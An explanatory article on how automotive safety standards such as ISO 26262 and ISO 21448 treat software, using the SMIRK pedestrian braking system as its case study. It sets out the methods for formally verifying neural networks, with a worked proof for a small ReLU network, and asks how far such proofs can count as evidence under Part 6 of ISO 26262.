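# Neural network formal verification as evidence under automotive safety standards

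## How do automotive standards decide that software is safe enough?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from technical systems that malfunction. For road vehicles, its main reference is ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The series adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, to road vehicles (ISO, 2018). It covers these systems, including their software, in all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. Part 6, which sets out the requirements for software (ISO, 2018), remains current after a review in 2024. The next edition is still being drafted, and ISO closed comments on a working draft of its vocabulary in March 2026.

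These standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a safe system may still carry some risk. Most of the series describes the work a manufacturer must do before it may claim that a system is safe.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of that work. It presents SMIRK, a pedestrian automatic emergency braking system, with the complete safety argument for its neural network component. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and when the time to collision with one of them falls below four seconds, the software passes the current camera image to a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. Another network compares the image with the training data and rejects unfamiliar input. Hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible before SMIRK brakes.

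### From hazard to software requirement

Safety analysis starts with the vehicle, before anyone writes software. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers list the ways a malfunction could hurt people and rate each one. Borg and colleagues found two hazards for SMIRK. It may miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it may brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. They call the second hazard ghost braking.

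Engineers rate a hazard on three scales. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure, the probability of being in a situation where the hazard matters, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates what the driver, rather than the car's electronics, can do about the hazard.

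A lookup table turns the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Below A is QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. When all three classes are 1 or above, the result depends only on their sum: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. One of its simplified examples is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, which is rated S3, E2 and C3 and therefore ASIL B.

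Borg and colleagues rated their two hazards in words. They gave a missed pedestrian very high severity but high controllability, since the driver can still brake. They gave ghost braking high severity and very low controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. If both hazards count as S3 and E4, a missed pedestrian at C1 comes to ASIL B and ghost braking at C3 comes to ASIL D. Ghost braking would then get the stricter treatment, even though it sounds milder.

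The driver's presence is therefore a major reason that integrity levels stay low. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant. Sudden steering with extreme force is rated ASIL D because nobody can control the car, but a simple limiter on steering force handles that hazard without any perception. A driver can usually correct the gentler errors that remain, so most of them are rated QM. At Level 3 and above, no attentive driver is there to correct these errors, so safety depends on the perception software.

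Applying the table is mechanical, but the ratings that go into it are matters of judgement. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 industrial hazard cases, all about one malfunction, unintended drive force. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed every case after a joint calibration session and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A senior engineer settled the rest.

For each hazard the engineers then write a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the vehicle that mitigates the hazard. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, trace what follows: engineers refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally into requirements on hardware and software. The goal takes the ASIL of its hazard, and every requirement below it inherits that level. In SMIRK the refinement looks like this:

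| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Brake automatically if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Network component, for missed pedestrians | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is under 4 seconds |
| Network component, for ghost braking | Reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data |
| Performance | Reach 93% accuracy within 80 m; miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m; locate them to within 50 cm |
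| Robustness | Identify pedestrians whatever their size, appearance or upright pose |

Some of these numbers have a physical basis. A car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so a range of 80 metres fits the time limit. But Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, and then confirmed it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. That shows the figure is achievable, but not that a braking system with this accuracy is safe enough.

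### The V model and the rigour principle

ISO 26262 arranges development as a V. Engineers work down the left arm, specifying the software safety requirements, designing the architecture, and then designing and writing the individual units. They then work up the right arm, verifying the units, integrating them and verifying the result, and testing the software embedded in its hardware. Salay and Czarnecki divide assurance in this process into verification, which checks each design step against the specification from the previous step, and testing, which runs the result at each level of integration.

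SMIRK's radar code shows how this works for ordinary software. A requirement states when the system must react, the architecture assigns the time-to-collision calculation to one module, and the unit design states the formula. A reviewer can check the code against the formula line by line, and a tester can enter distances and speeds and compare the results with the formula's.

The ASIL determines how thoroughly engineers must do all this. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in Part 6, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage. For each ASIL, the standard marks a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give the example of error handling, where the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation at ASIL C but adds independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D. The standard also recommends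 formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, at the two highest levels.

The list includes no measurement of how often the finished software fails. The reasoning, which Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle, is that if engineers develop software with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. For hardware, Werling and colleagues explain, engineers take component failure rates from databases and field evidence, calculate how often random failures would violate a safety goal, and compare the result with a limit that depends on the ASIL.

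According to Werling and colleagues, no broadly accepted statistical method exists for validating software reliability, so the industry relies on processes that past projects have shown to work. Measuring reliability directly would be hard. For a partly blocked lane, they allow a failure probability of 5 in 10 million encounters, and a manufacturer would need about two million encounters without a failure to demonstrate that by trial alone.

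The rigour principle is thus an inference from experience with programs that people specified, wrote and could read. It gives good grounds for trusting the radar code, but it is much less clear how far it supports trust in the pedestrian detector.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 is also limited because it assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses only departures from it. Suppose SMIRK's detector misses a child in an unusual coat and the car hits the child, even though the code has no bugs, the chip works and the network computes its output correctly from its weights. ISO 26262 would not cover this hazard, because nothing malfunctioned.

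Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre. Intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate it. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers resolve every error they find, but with perception they can only make such cases rarer.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses this kind of harm. Its central term is functional insufficiency, which ISO (2022) divides into insufficiencies of specification, where the requirements omit something that matters, and performance insufficiencies, where the system cannot perform well enough to meet its requirements. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, which would be an insufficiency of specification on a road where someone might be lying injured. Failing to detect an upright adult would be a performance insufficiency. A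 triggering condition, such as an unusual coat or low sun, turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

This standard covers insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, while ISO 26262 covers electronic and software faults. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, meaning one built in during design, but holds that the remedies differ. A separate standard covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's security.

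Under ISO 21448, engineers verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The criterion may be a rate, such as accidents per kilometre, which they derive from traffic statistics. It is difficult to turn such a rate for the whole vehicle into a requirement on one network. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on this step, and Salay and Czarnecki, writing while it was still a draft, noted that it had no software-level counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262. Engineers assessing a pedestrian detector therefore have a list of methods made for code from ISO 26262 and a target for the whole car from ISO 21448, but little to connect the two.

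In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI elements in road vehicles, including trained models (ISO, 2024). It adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for these elements, but Werling and colleagues point out that it does not grade its methods by integrity level.

### Operating conditions and the assurance argument

Any claim about risk depends on where and when the car drives. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a function is meant to work. SMIRK's deliberately small ODD covers rural single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Narrowing the ODD is itself a safety measure. In their worked examples, Werling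 and colleagues drop automatic lane changes from a traffic-jam system because the required failure rate looks unrealistic for the planned sensors.

The manufacturer must then present an assurance argument, which ISO 26262 calls a safety case, connecting the claim that a system is acceptably safe to the evidence for it. Under the standard's definition, reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, this evidence must be compiled from the work products of development, such as requirement documents, review records and test results. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the argument must let a reader trace the finished software back to the hazards and give reasons for believing that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete.

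Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS to build the safety case for SMIRK. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence in six stages, from scoping to deployment. The safety case was large even though SMIRK's operational design domain was small.

The SMIRK safety case is weakest in the links between its evidence and its claims. For example, it requires the detector to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but the evidence comes from eight simulated figures, three of which the team kept out of development for the final verification. This is defensible within SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD), because the team defined the pedestrian population from the simulator's own catalogue. The same argument would fail on a real road, however well the network had done in the tests.

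### Why trained networks raise the question of proof

The V model assumes a complete specification at every level and a design that people can inspect, but a trained network has neither. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki conclude that rules, such as requiring a pedestrian to be less than nine feet tall, can only partly specify what counts as a pedestrian. Developers use examples instead, but a set of examples is always incomplete.

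A reviewer also cannot read a neural network's design, since it consists of numerical weights that nobody wrote. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect by weighting each method in Part 6 by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a specification exists but people cannot interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods do. Testing is less affected because it needs only inputs and outputs.

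Formal verification may recover some of this. Researchers have written programs that prove statements about a trained network for every input in a stated set, without anyone having to understand the weights. AMLAS accepts either testing or formal verification as evidence that a model meets its requirements, and Borg and colleagues chose testing because it was more mature for networks like theirs. It is still unclear whether these proofs can fill the role ISO 26262 gives formal verification for software at ASIL C and D, and how much of a safety goal such as "brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" they can support.

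## What does a proof about a neural network establish?

A trained neural network is a mathematical function, f. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image, combines them in layers according to its weights, and returns another list, such as scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Engineers choose a set of inputs X and a condition P on the output, and a proof shows that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X.

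X usually contains infinitely many inputs, or at least far more than anyone could try. A test covers only the inputs that the tester ran, whereas a proof covers all of X but nothing outside it.

### Stating a property

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype replaces a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories, with the lowest score marking the best one. In the first property, X contains every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower. P requires the score for "clear of conflict", the advisory to stay on course, to be at most 1500 (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network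 Verification with PyRAT*).

Distances and speeds have a clear physical meaning, so an engineer can write down such a set directly. Pixels do not, and no rule fully captures what a pedestrian looks like, so researchers usually prove something narrower about image networks, called local robustness. They take one image x₀ that the network labels "pedestrian" and a small number ε, and set:

- X = all images in which every pixel differs from x₀ by at most ε
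- P = the score for "pedestrian" is higher than every other score

A proof of this claim, called a certificate for x₀, shows that no change of up to ε per pixel can alter the label the network gives to that one image.

In output reachability, the engineer names a set of unwanted outputs U and asks whether any input in X leads to one of them. For a steering network, X might be all sensor readings from a car centred on a straight road, and U all steering angles above five degrees. The condition P is that f(x) lies outside U. The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can produce from inputs in X, and the property holds exactly when this set does not overlap U.

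### Proved, disproved or undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such claims, and it has three possible outcomes. It may report that the property holds. It may return a counterexample, a specific input in X whose output violates P, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Or it may stop without deciding, because it ran out of time or its calculation was too coarse, which leaves the property neither proved nor disproved.

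*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that searches for a counterexample and reports "proved" whenever it finds none will approve every true property. It will also approve any false property whose counterexamples it misses.

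SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, roughly works by sampling the input set and searching for the most extreme outputs. It reports that the property holds if those outputs stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

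For a safety argument, soundness matters more than completeness. An undecided property leaves a visible gap in the evidence, but a false proof fills the gap with something untrue. The competition's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for an undecided one and minus 150 for a wrong one. (Even a verifier with a sound method can contain programming errors.)

Complete verifiers also leave some properties undecided in practice because they run out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness properties of six image networks, all trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the verifier left 2,994 properties undecided, about 5% overall and 14% for one network.

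### A proof by hand

The calculations inside a verifier are simple enough to do on paper for a tiny network. Most verification research concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU is active when its input is at least zero and inactive when it is below. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

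Let X be all inputs with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and let P be y > 0.15.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. It tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the first ReLU is always active and passes it on unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so the second ReLU returns something between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on y is therefore 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. That is below 0.15, so the property remains undecided.

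No input gives −0.2, because x₁ would have to be 0.2 in the first ReLU and 0.6 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not record that both use the same x₁. In a starker example from Lemesle and colleagues, x lies between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic puts x − x, which is always 0, between −2 and 2.

A linear relaxation keeps the connection. Write b for x₁ − x₂. Between b = −0.1 and b = 0.5, the graph of ReLU(b) is flat up to zero and then climbs to 0.5. The straight line joining its two ends lies on or above it everywhere, so

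ReLU(b) ≤ (5/6)(b + 0.1)

Putting this line in place of the second ReLU gives a lower bound on y that is a plain linear expression:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = (x₁ + 11x₂ − 0.5)/6

This expression increases with both inputs, so it is smallest at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.8/6, or about 0.133. This is much better than −0.2 but still below 0.15, so the property remains undecided. The network's actual output at that point is 0.2. The bound is too low because the line lies above the true ReLU there.

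The last step is to split on the sign of b. If b is at least zero, the second ReLU outputs b, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If b is negative, the second ReLU outputs 0, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. These cases cover every input in X, so y is never below 0.2 and the property holds.

If P were y > 0.25, the input x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.1 would be a counterexample. Splitting the input range also proves P, because y stays above 0.15 in both halves. If x₁ is at least 0.3, b cannot be negative and y is at least 0.2. If x₁ is at most 0.3, b lies between −0.1 and 0.2, so the line that bounds the ReLU from above fits more tightly and the lower bound on y rises to about 0.167.

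### The main kinds of verifier

**Bound propagation** automates the first two steps of the example. The verifier starts with a region of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a region that contains every value that can occur there. If the whole final region satisfies P, so does every real output. The method is based on abstract interpretation, a theory computer scientists developed for analysing ordinary programs.

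The methods differ mainly in the shapes they use. Boxes, as in interval arithmetic, take about as much computation as running the network twice. Zonotopes describe each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, so x − x comes out as exactly zero. Other tools compute an upper and a lower line for every neuron, and α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the result. That would not help in the example, where only the upper line matters. All these methods are sound, at least for the network as a function on real numbers, but none is complete by itself.

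**Solvers** treat the search for a counterexample as a system of constraints. For the example, the solver looks for values of x₁ and x₂ within their limits that make y at most 0.15. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property. Everything in the system is linear except the ReLUs. In mixed-integer programming, each undecided ReLU gets a switch z that must be 0 or 1. Writing p for the output of the second ReLU and s for a helper variable, the encoding that Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe becomes:

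x₁ − x₂ = p − s, with p ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, p ≤ 0.5(1 − z) and s ≤ 0.1z

When z = 0, s must be zero and the ReLU is active, and when z = 1, p must be zero and the ReLU is inactive. If the solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints reduce to the same sloping line as before, and the bound is again 0.133.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic, can do the same job. One is Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues. It starts with values that may violate some ReLUs and repairs the violations one at a time. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. Reluplex proved the first ACAS Xu property for 41 of the 45 networks, after about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. Each network had only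 300 ReLUs.

**Branch and bound** combines the two approaches. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem, using a method that takes little compute. If these bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem and computes bounds for each part. In the example, the bound misses the target by 0.017 before the split and meets it with a margin of at least 0.05 afterwards. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound too.

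The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete once the bounds settle the part at the end of every branch. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that the bounds nearly always improve from one split to the next. Their method therefore skips several levels of the tree at a time, and it cut average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems with small images.

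Results from VNN-COMP 2026 show how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splits, while α,β-CROWN uses similar bounds with splitting. In the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Part of the gap may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

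### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so a network with n of them may have 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these cases, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough. But no known method does so for every network.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input in X with a given kind of output is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for solving any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

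The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and the task is to find values that make at least one term in every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A neuron can negate a variable by computing 1 − x, and one ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

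The value computed for each clause of the 3-SAT formula is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The last neuron adds these values, so with n clauses it can output n exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such outputs are reachable would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The inputs of a real network can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction also has to force them to the ends of that range. Katz and colleagues added a check for this to the network, computing

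ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

and requiring a result between 0 and ε. But an input of 0.5 passes as well, because both terms are then zero. Requiring a result of exactly ε closes the loophole, since only 0 and 1 produce it.

Sälzer and Lange repaired this half of the proof and also the other half, which shows that the problem is in NP. Their nondeterministic algorithm guesses which ReLUs are active, leaving a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

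These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify than the artificial ones in the proofs. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that, under a standard assumption similar to the one above, some networks remain hard to verify after random noise is added to every weight. Hardness therefore does not always depend on a precise alignment of the weights that a little noise would destroy. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

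An engineer has to choose between fast verifiers that leave many true properties undecided and exact ones whose running time is unpredictable, and this choice matters more for larger networks.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Another option is to accept a small chance of error. Randomized smoothing is the best-known method of this kind for image classifiers. It builds a new classifier g from the network f. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on the copies and returns the most common label.

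Suppose there are two labels, and f says "pedestrian" for a noisy copy of x₀ with probability p, where p is above one half. A theorem then guarantees that g says "pedestrian" for every image within a distance R of x₀:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance means the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The theorem holds for any f, however large, because it depends only on the network's outputs.

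The guarantee is probabilistic because p has to be estimated from samples. If f outputs "pedestrian" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, R is then about 0.62. Spread evenly over the 10,000 pixels of a small greyscale image, that is a change of about 0.006 per pixel, or less than two of the usual 256 grey levels. The guarantee applies to g, not f, so the car would have to run the network many times on each image.

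Other probabilistic methods weaken "for every x in X" instead. Two VNN-COMP entrants, NNV and n2v, offer conformal prediction, which runs the network on random inputs from X and derives a region that, with a stated probability, contains the output for a new random input. NNV's developers say that it works better on large networks and inputs than their exact methods, but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

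The worked example shows what such a guarantee can miss. The property y > 0.201 fails only for x₂ up to 0.1005, which is 0.25% of X. If a tester draws 100 inputs uniformly at random, there is a 78% chance that none of them violates the property. A statement that the property holds for at least 99% of X would be correct, and may be all an engineer needs if inputs in use are also uniformly distributed. But an attacker or an unusual road could produce the violating inputs far more often.

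### Whether the property was the right one

Every proof described here takes X and P as given, so none shows that X and P express what safety requires. Katz and colleagues met this problem in their second ACAS Xu property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. These were real violations, but the property was too strict. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour their previous advisory, and an aircraft that has just had a different one may keep it for a while.

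In that case the counterexamples led people to look again. A property that is too weak gives no such warning, because the verifier proves it. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is locally robust around every image for any ε, but it would make a car brake constantly. Local robustness, as usually defined, requires the network to preserve the label it gives x₀ itself. If the network overlooks a child in x₀, a valid certificate therefore shows that it also overlooks the child in every image within ε of x₀. And if an engineer mistypes the limits on X so that no input satisfies them all, every property holds, because no input can violate it.

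Such mistakes are easier to catch with an independent description of correct behaviour. ACAS Xu had one in its lookup table, and Lemesle and colleagues cite work that turned the whole table into a property, requiring the network to make only decisions that the table allows. No such table exists for detecting pedestrians in camera images. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan, of the safety consultancy Adelard, object that the neighbourhoods in robustness proofs are arbitrary and that nobody can list in advance the images around which a car's network should be stable. They find it unclear which safety claim, if any, such a proof could support.

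## Does ISO 26262 require formal verification, and can a neural network meet the requirement?

ISO 26262 does not require formal verification at any Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Part 6 of the 2018 edition lists it in two tables, one for verifying software architecture and one for verifying software units, the smallest pieces of software that engineers test separately. Both tables mark formal verification "o" (no recommendation either way) at ASIL A and B and "+" (recommended) at ASIL C and D. Inspection and control flow analysis are marked "++" (highly recommended) at C and D.

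The 2011 edition already rated formal verification "recommended" at ASIL C and D in its architecture table, according to AbsInt, a company that sells code analysis tools. In the 2018 unit table, formal verification has the same rating at ASIL D as pair programming, in which two developers write code together at one screen.

### Omitting or replacing a method

A requirement in ISO 26262 is much more binding than a method in one of its tables. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) obliges a developer to meet every requirement unless the project has tailored its safety activities and shown that the requirement does not apply, or has a rationale for non-compliance that has passed an evaluation. For unit verification, the developer must provide evidence that the unit complies with its design and its hardware interface, has enough computing resources and does nothing unintended. The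 methods in the table are ways of getting that evidence.

The numbering of a table's rows determines how freely a developer may choose among the listed methods. If the rows run 1, 2, 3, all recommended and highly recommended methods apply, and a developer who substitutes an unlisted method must explain why it meets the requirement. If the rows run 1a, 1b, 1c, the developer picks a suitable combination, should prefer the higher-rated methods, and justifies the combination as a whole. Both tables that list formal verification use letters, so a developer who omits it at ASIL D doesn't have to justify the omission separately, only explain why the chosen methods are sufficient.

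NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262*, which maps one of the company's software processes to the standard, shows how little justification a company can need for omitting a method. NVIDIA omits pair programming because its engineers work in different places and type and read at different speeds.

The same rule allows a developer to rely more heavily on proof. The rationale may cover a single method, and ISO adds that the tables imply no bias against methods they do not list. A developer may therefore argue that a proof replaces tests, or use a kind of proof that the table does not list. The proof must still show that the unit meets the requirement, and experience with ordinary code gives some idea of what that takes.

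### Proofs about ordinary code at Scania

In *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry*, Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues describe six case studies over eight years at Scania, a Swedish truck and bus maker. They had some successes but did not manage to introduce formal methods on a larger scale.

The best result was for a module that controls a truck's dual-circuit steering. The module has ten C functions and no loops. The engineers wrote a contract for each function, stating what it may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. A tool called VCC then checked each function against its contract, assuming the other functions met theirs.

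Of the module's 27 requirements, all written in ordinary prose, only 14 were suitable for the study because they concerned this module alone and defined outputs in terms of inputs. The team proved 10, ran out of time for the other four, and found a possible inconsistency between two requirements. Verifying the module took 165 seconds of computing time but months of the team's work. To avoid writing contracts for a few functions, the team inlined them, copying their code into the functions that call them, but some runs then did not finish within hours.

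The team could not verify a second module, which calculates torque losses. They wanted to prove that the sum of several contributions to the total loss stays within a given interval, but VCC could not reason about floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most fractions, and the specification was too vague. Neural network verifiers must prove a similar property, that outputs computed from sums of floating-point products stay within bounds. They can handle such sums, but often by treating the numbers as exact.

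The written requirements were so ambiguous that the team often had to read the code to interpret them. Nyberg and colleagues therefore ask whether even the successful proofs showed only that the implementation behaves as coded, rather than as its designers intended. A robustness proof that takes the network's own label as its reference has the same weakness.

In another study of the steering system, the existing test suite missed three of ten errors that researchers had inserted by hand. But Nyberg and colleagues note that a cost-conscious department needs a reason to go beyond what ISO 26262 requires. They suggest the reason could be that proof takes less time or money than conventional verification of the most critical parts.

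### Proofs that replace tests at NVIDIA

NVIDIA makes a stronger case for proof with a process built on SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for formal verification. Developers write requirements as contracts in the code, and the GNATprove tool checks that the code always fulfils them. It also proves that the code is free of run-time errors such as divisions by zero and out-of-range memory accesses.

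In return, the process drops a good deal of other work:

- Developers write no unit tests for requirements that they have proved.
- They do not measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, for a fully proved subprogram.
- The limit on how many branches a subprogram may have does not apply to proved code.
- At ASIL D, a developer may explain a gap in coverage only by formal verification.

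NVIDIA thus replaces tests that the standard highly recommends with a method that it only recommends. The argument that this complies is NVIDIA's own, not an assessor's, but it fits the rule on rationales. It also depends on trust in the proof tool, GNATprove. The tool's supplier, AdaCore, qualifies it for ASIL D software where its role requires qualification.

Reviewers still confirm by hand that the contracts are correct and complete, and they inspect the code for unintended functions. Any requirement that developers cannot write as a contract goes through ordinary inspection and testing.

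NVIDIA's argument works because the contracts are precise and the units are small enough to verify separately. A trained network also has a precise mathematical definition, so a verifier can analyze it directly, but training produces no contract for the network or its parts.

### Part 6 applied to a trained network

Salay and colleagues went through the methods in the 2011 edition to see which ones still work for machine learning. Of the 75 they counted in Part 6, 34 apply to single units, and they sorted these into three groups:

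- **Directly usable.** These are mostly methods that need only inputs and outputs, such as testing at boundary values. Fault injection also belongs here, because engineers can break a network's connections or change its weights at random.
- **Usable after adaptation.** A walk-through, in which the developer leads colleagues through the code, does not work on a list of weights, but something similar might.
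- **Not applicable.** About 40% of the methods make sense only for programs. One example is the rule against using the same variable name for more than one purpose.

They also found that most of the highly recommended methods that carry over directly do so at the lower integrity levels, where the risk is lower. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports that Swedish automotive experts reached a similar view in a series of workshops, concluding that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks).

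Sorting the main methods of the 2018 unit table in the same spirit gives roughly this result:

| Method | Rating at ASIL D | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | ++ | Reviewers can read the training code and the data, but not the weights |
| Control flow analysis | ++ | Finds almost nothing, because every input usually takes the same path through the layers |
| Static code analysis | ++ | Covers the program that runs the network, not what the network has learned |
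| Requirements-based test | ++ | Works as it does for code, if there is a requirement to test against |
| Fault injection test | ++ | Works |
| Resource usage evaluation | ++ | Works, and the running time often varies less than for ordinary code |
| Pair programming | + | Helps with the training code only |
| Formal verification | + | Works for any property that someone can state mathematically |

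Some of these methods are misleading when applied to a neural network. A single image makes the program execute nearly every line, so a tester can report almost complete coverage after one test.

Formal verification is one of the few methods in the table that examine the network's weights. The 2018 table has a row for static analysis based on abstract interpretation, which the standard recommends at all four levels. Bound propagation uses the same theory, so a developer could reasonably list its results under that row as well.

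### How much of Part 6 survives

In their later study of the same edition, Salay and Czarnecki turned this kind of sorting into a score. For an integrity level a and a set of methods M, it is:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a), with both sums over all methods m in M

R(m, a) is the weight of method m at level a, which is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method, 1 if it recommends it and 0 otherwise. C(m) is 1 if the method still works under the condition and 0 if not. Salay and Czarnecki calculated the score separately for verification methods and testing methods, then averaged each over the four levels.

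| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector lacks both. The study doesn't score that combination, but any method that works when both are missing also works when only one is. Therefore, at most 26% of the weighted verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can be used on the detector.

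Formal verification cannot raise the score by much. In the 2011 table for verifying a unit's design and code, five methods are highly recommended at ASIL D, two are recommended, and one has no recommendation. Formal verification is one of the two recommended methods and contributes 1 to a total weight of 12. If it were the only method that worked for a network, the network would score 1/12, or about 0.08, at ASIL D and zero at ASIL A.

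But the standard does not add up points, so a developer with a low score can still comply if the rationale for the remaining methods is convincing. The score is better read as a measure of how much customary evidence that rationale has to replace.

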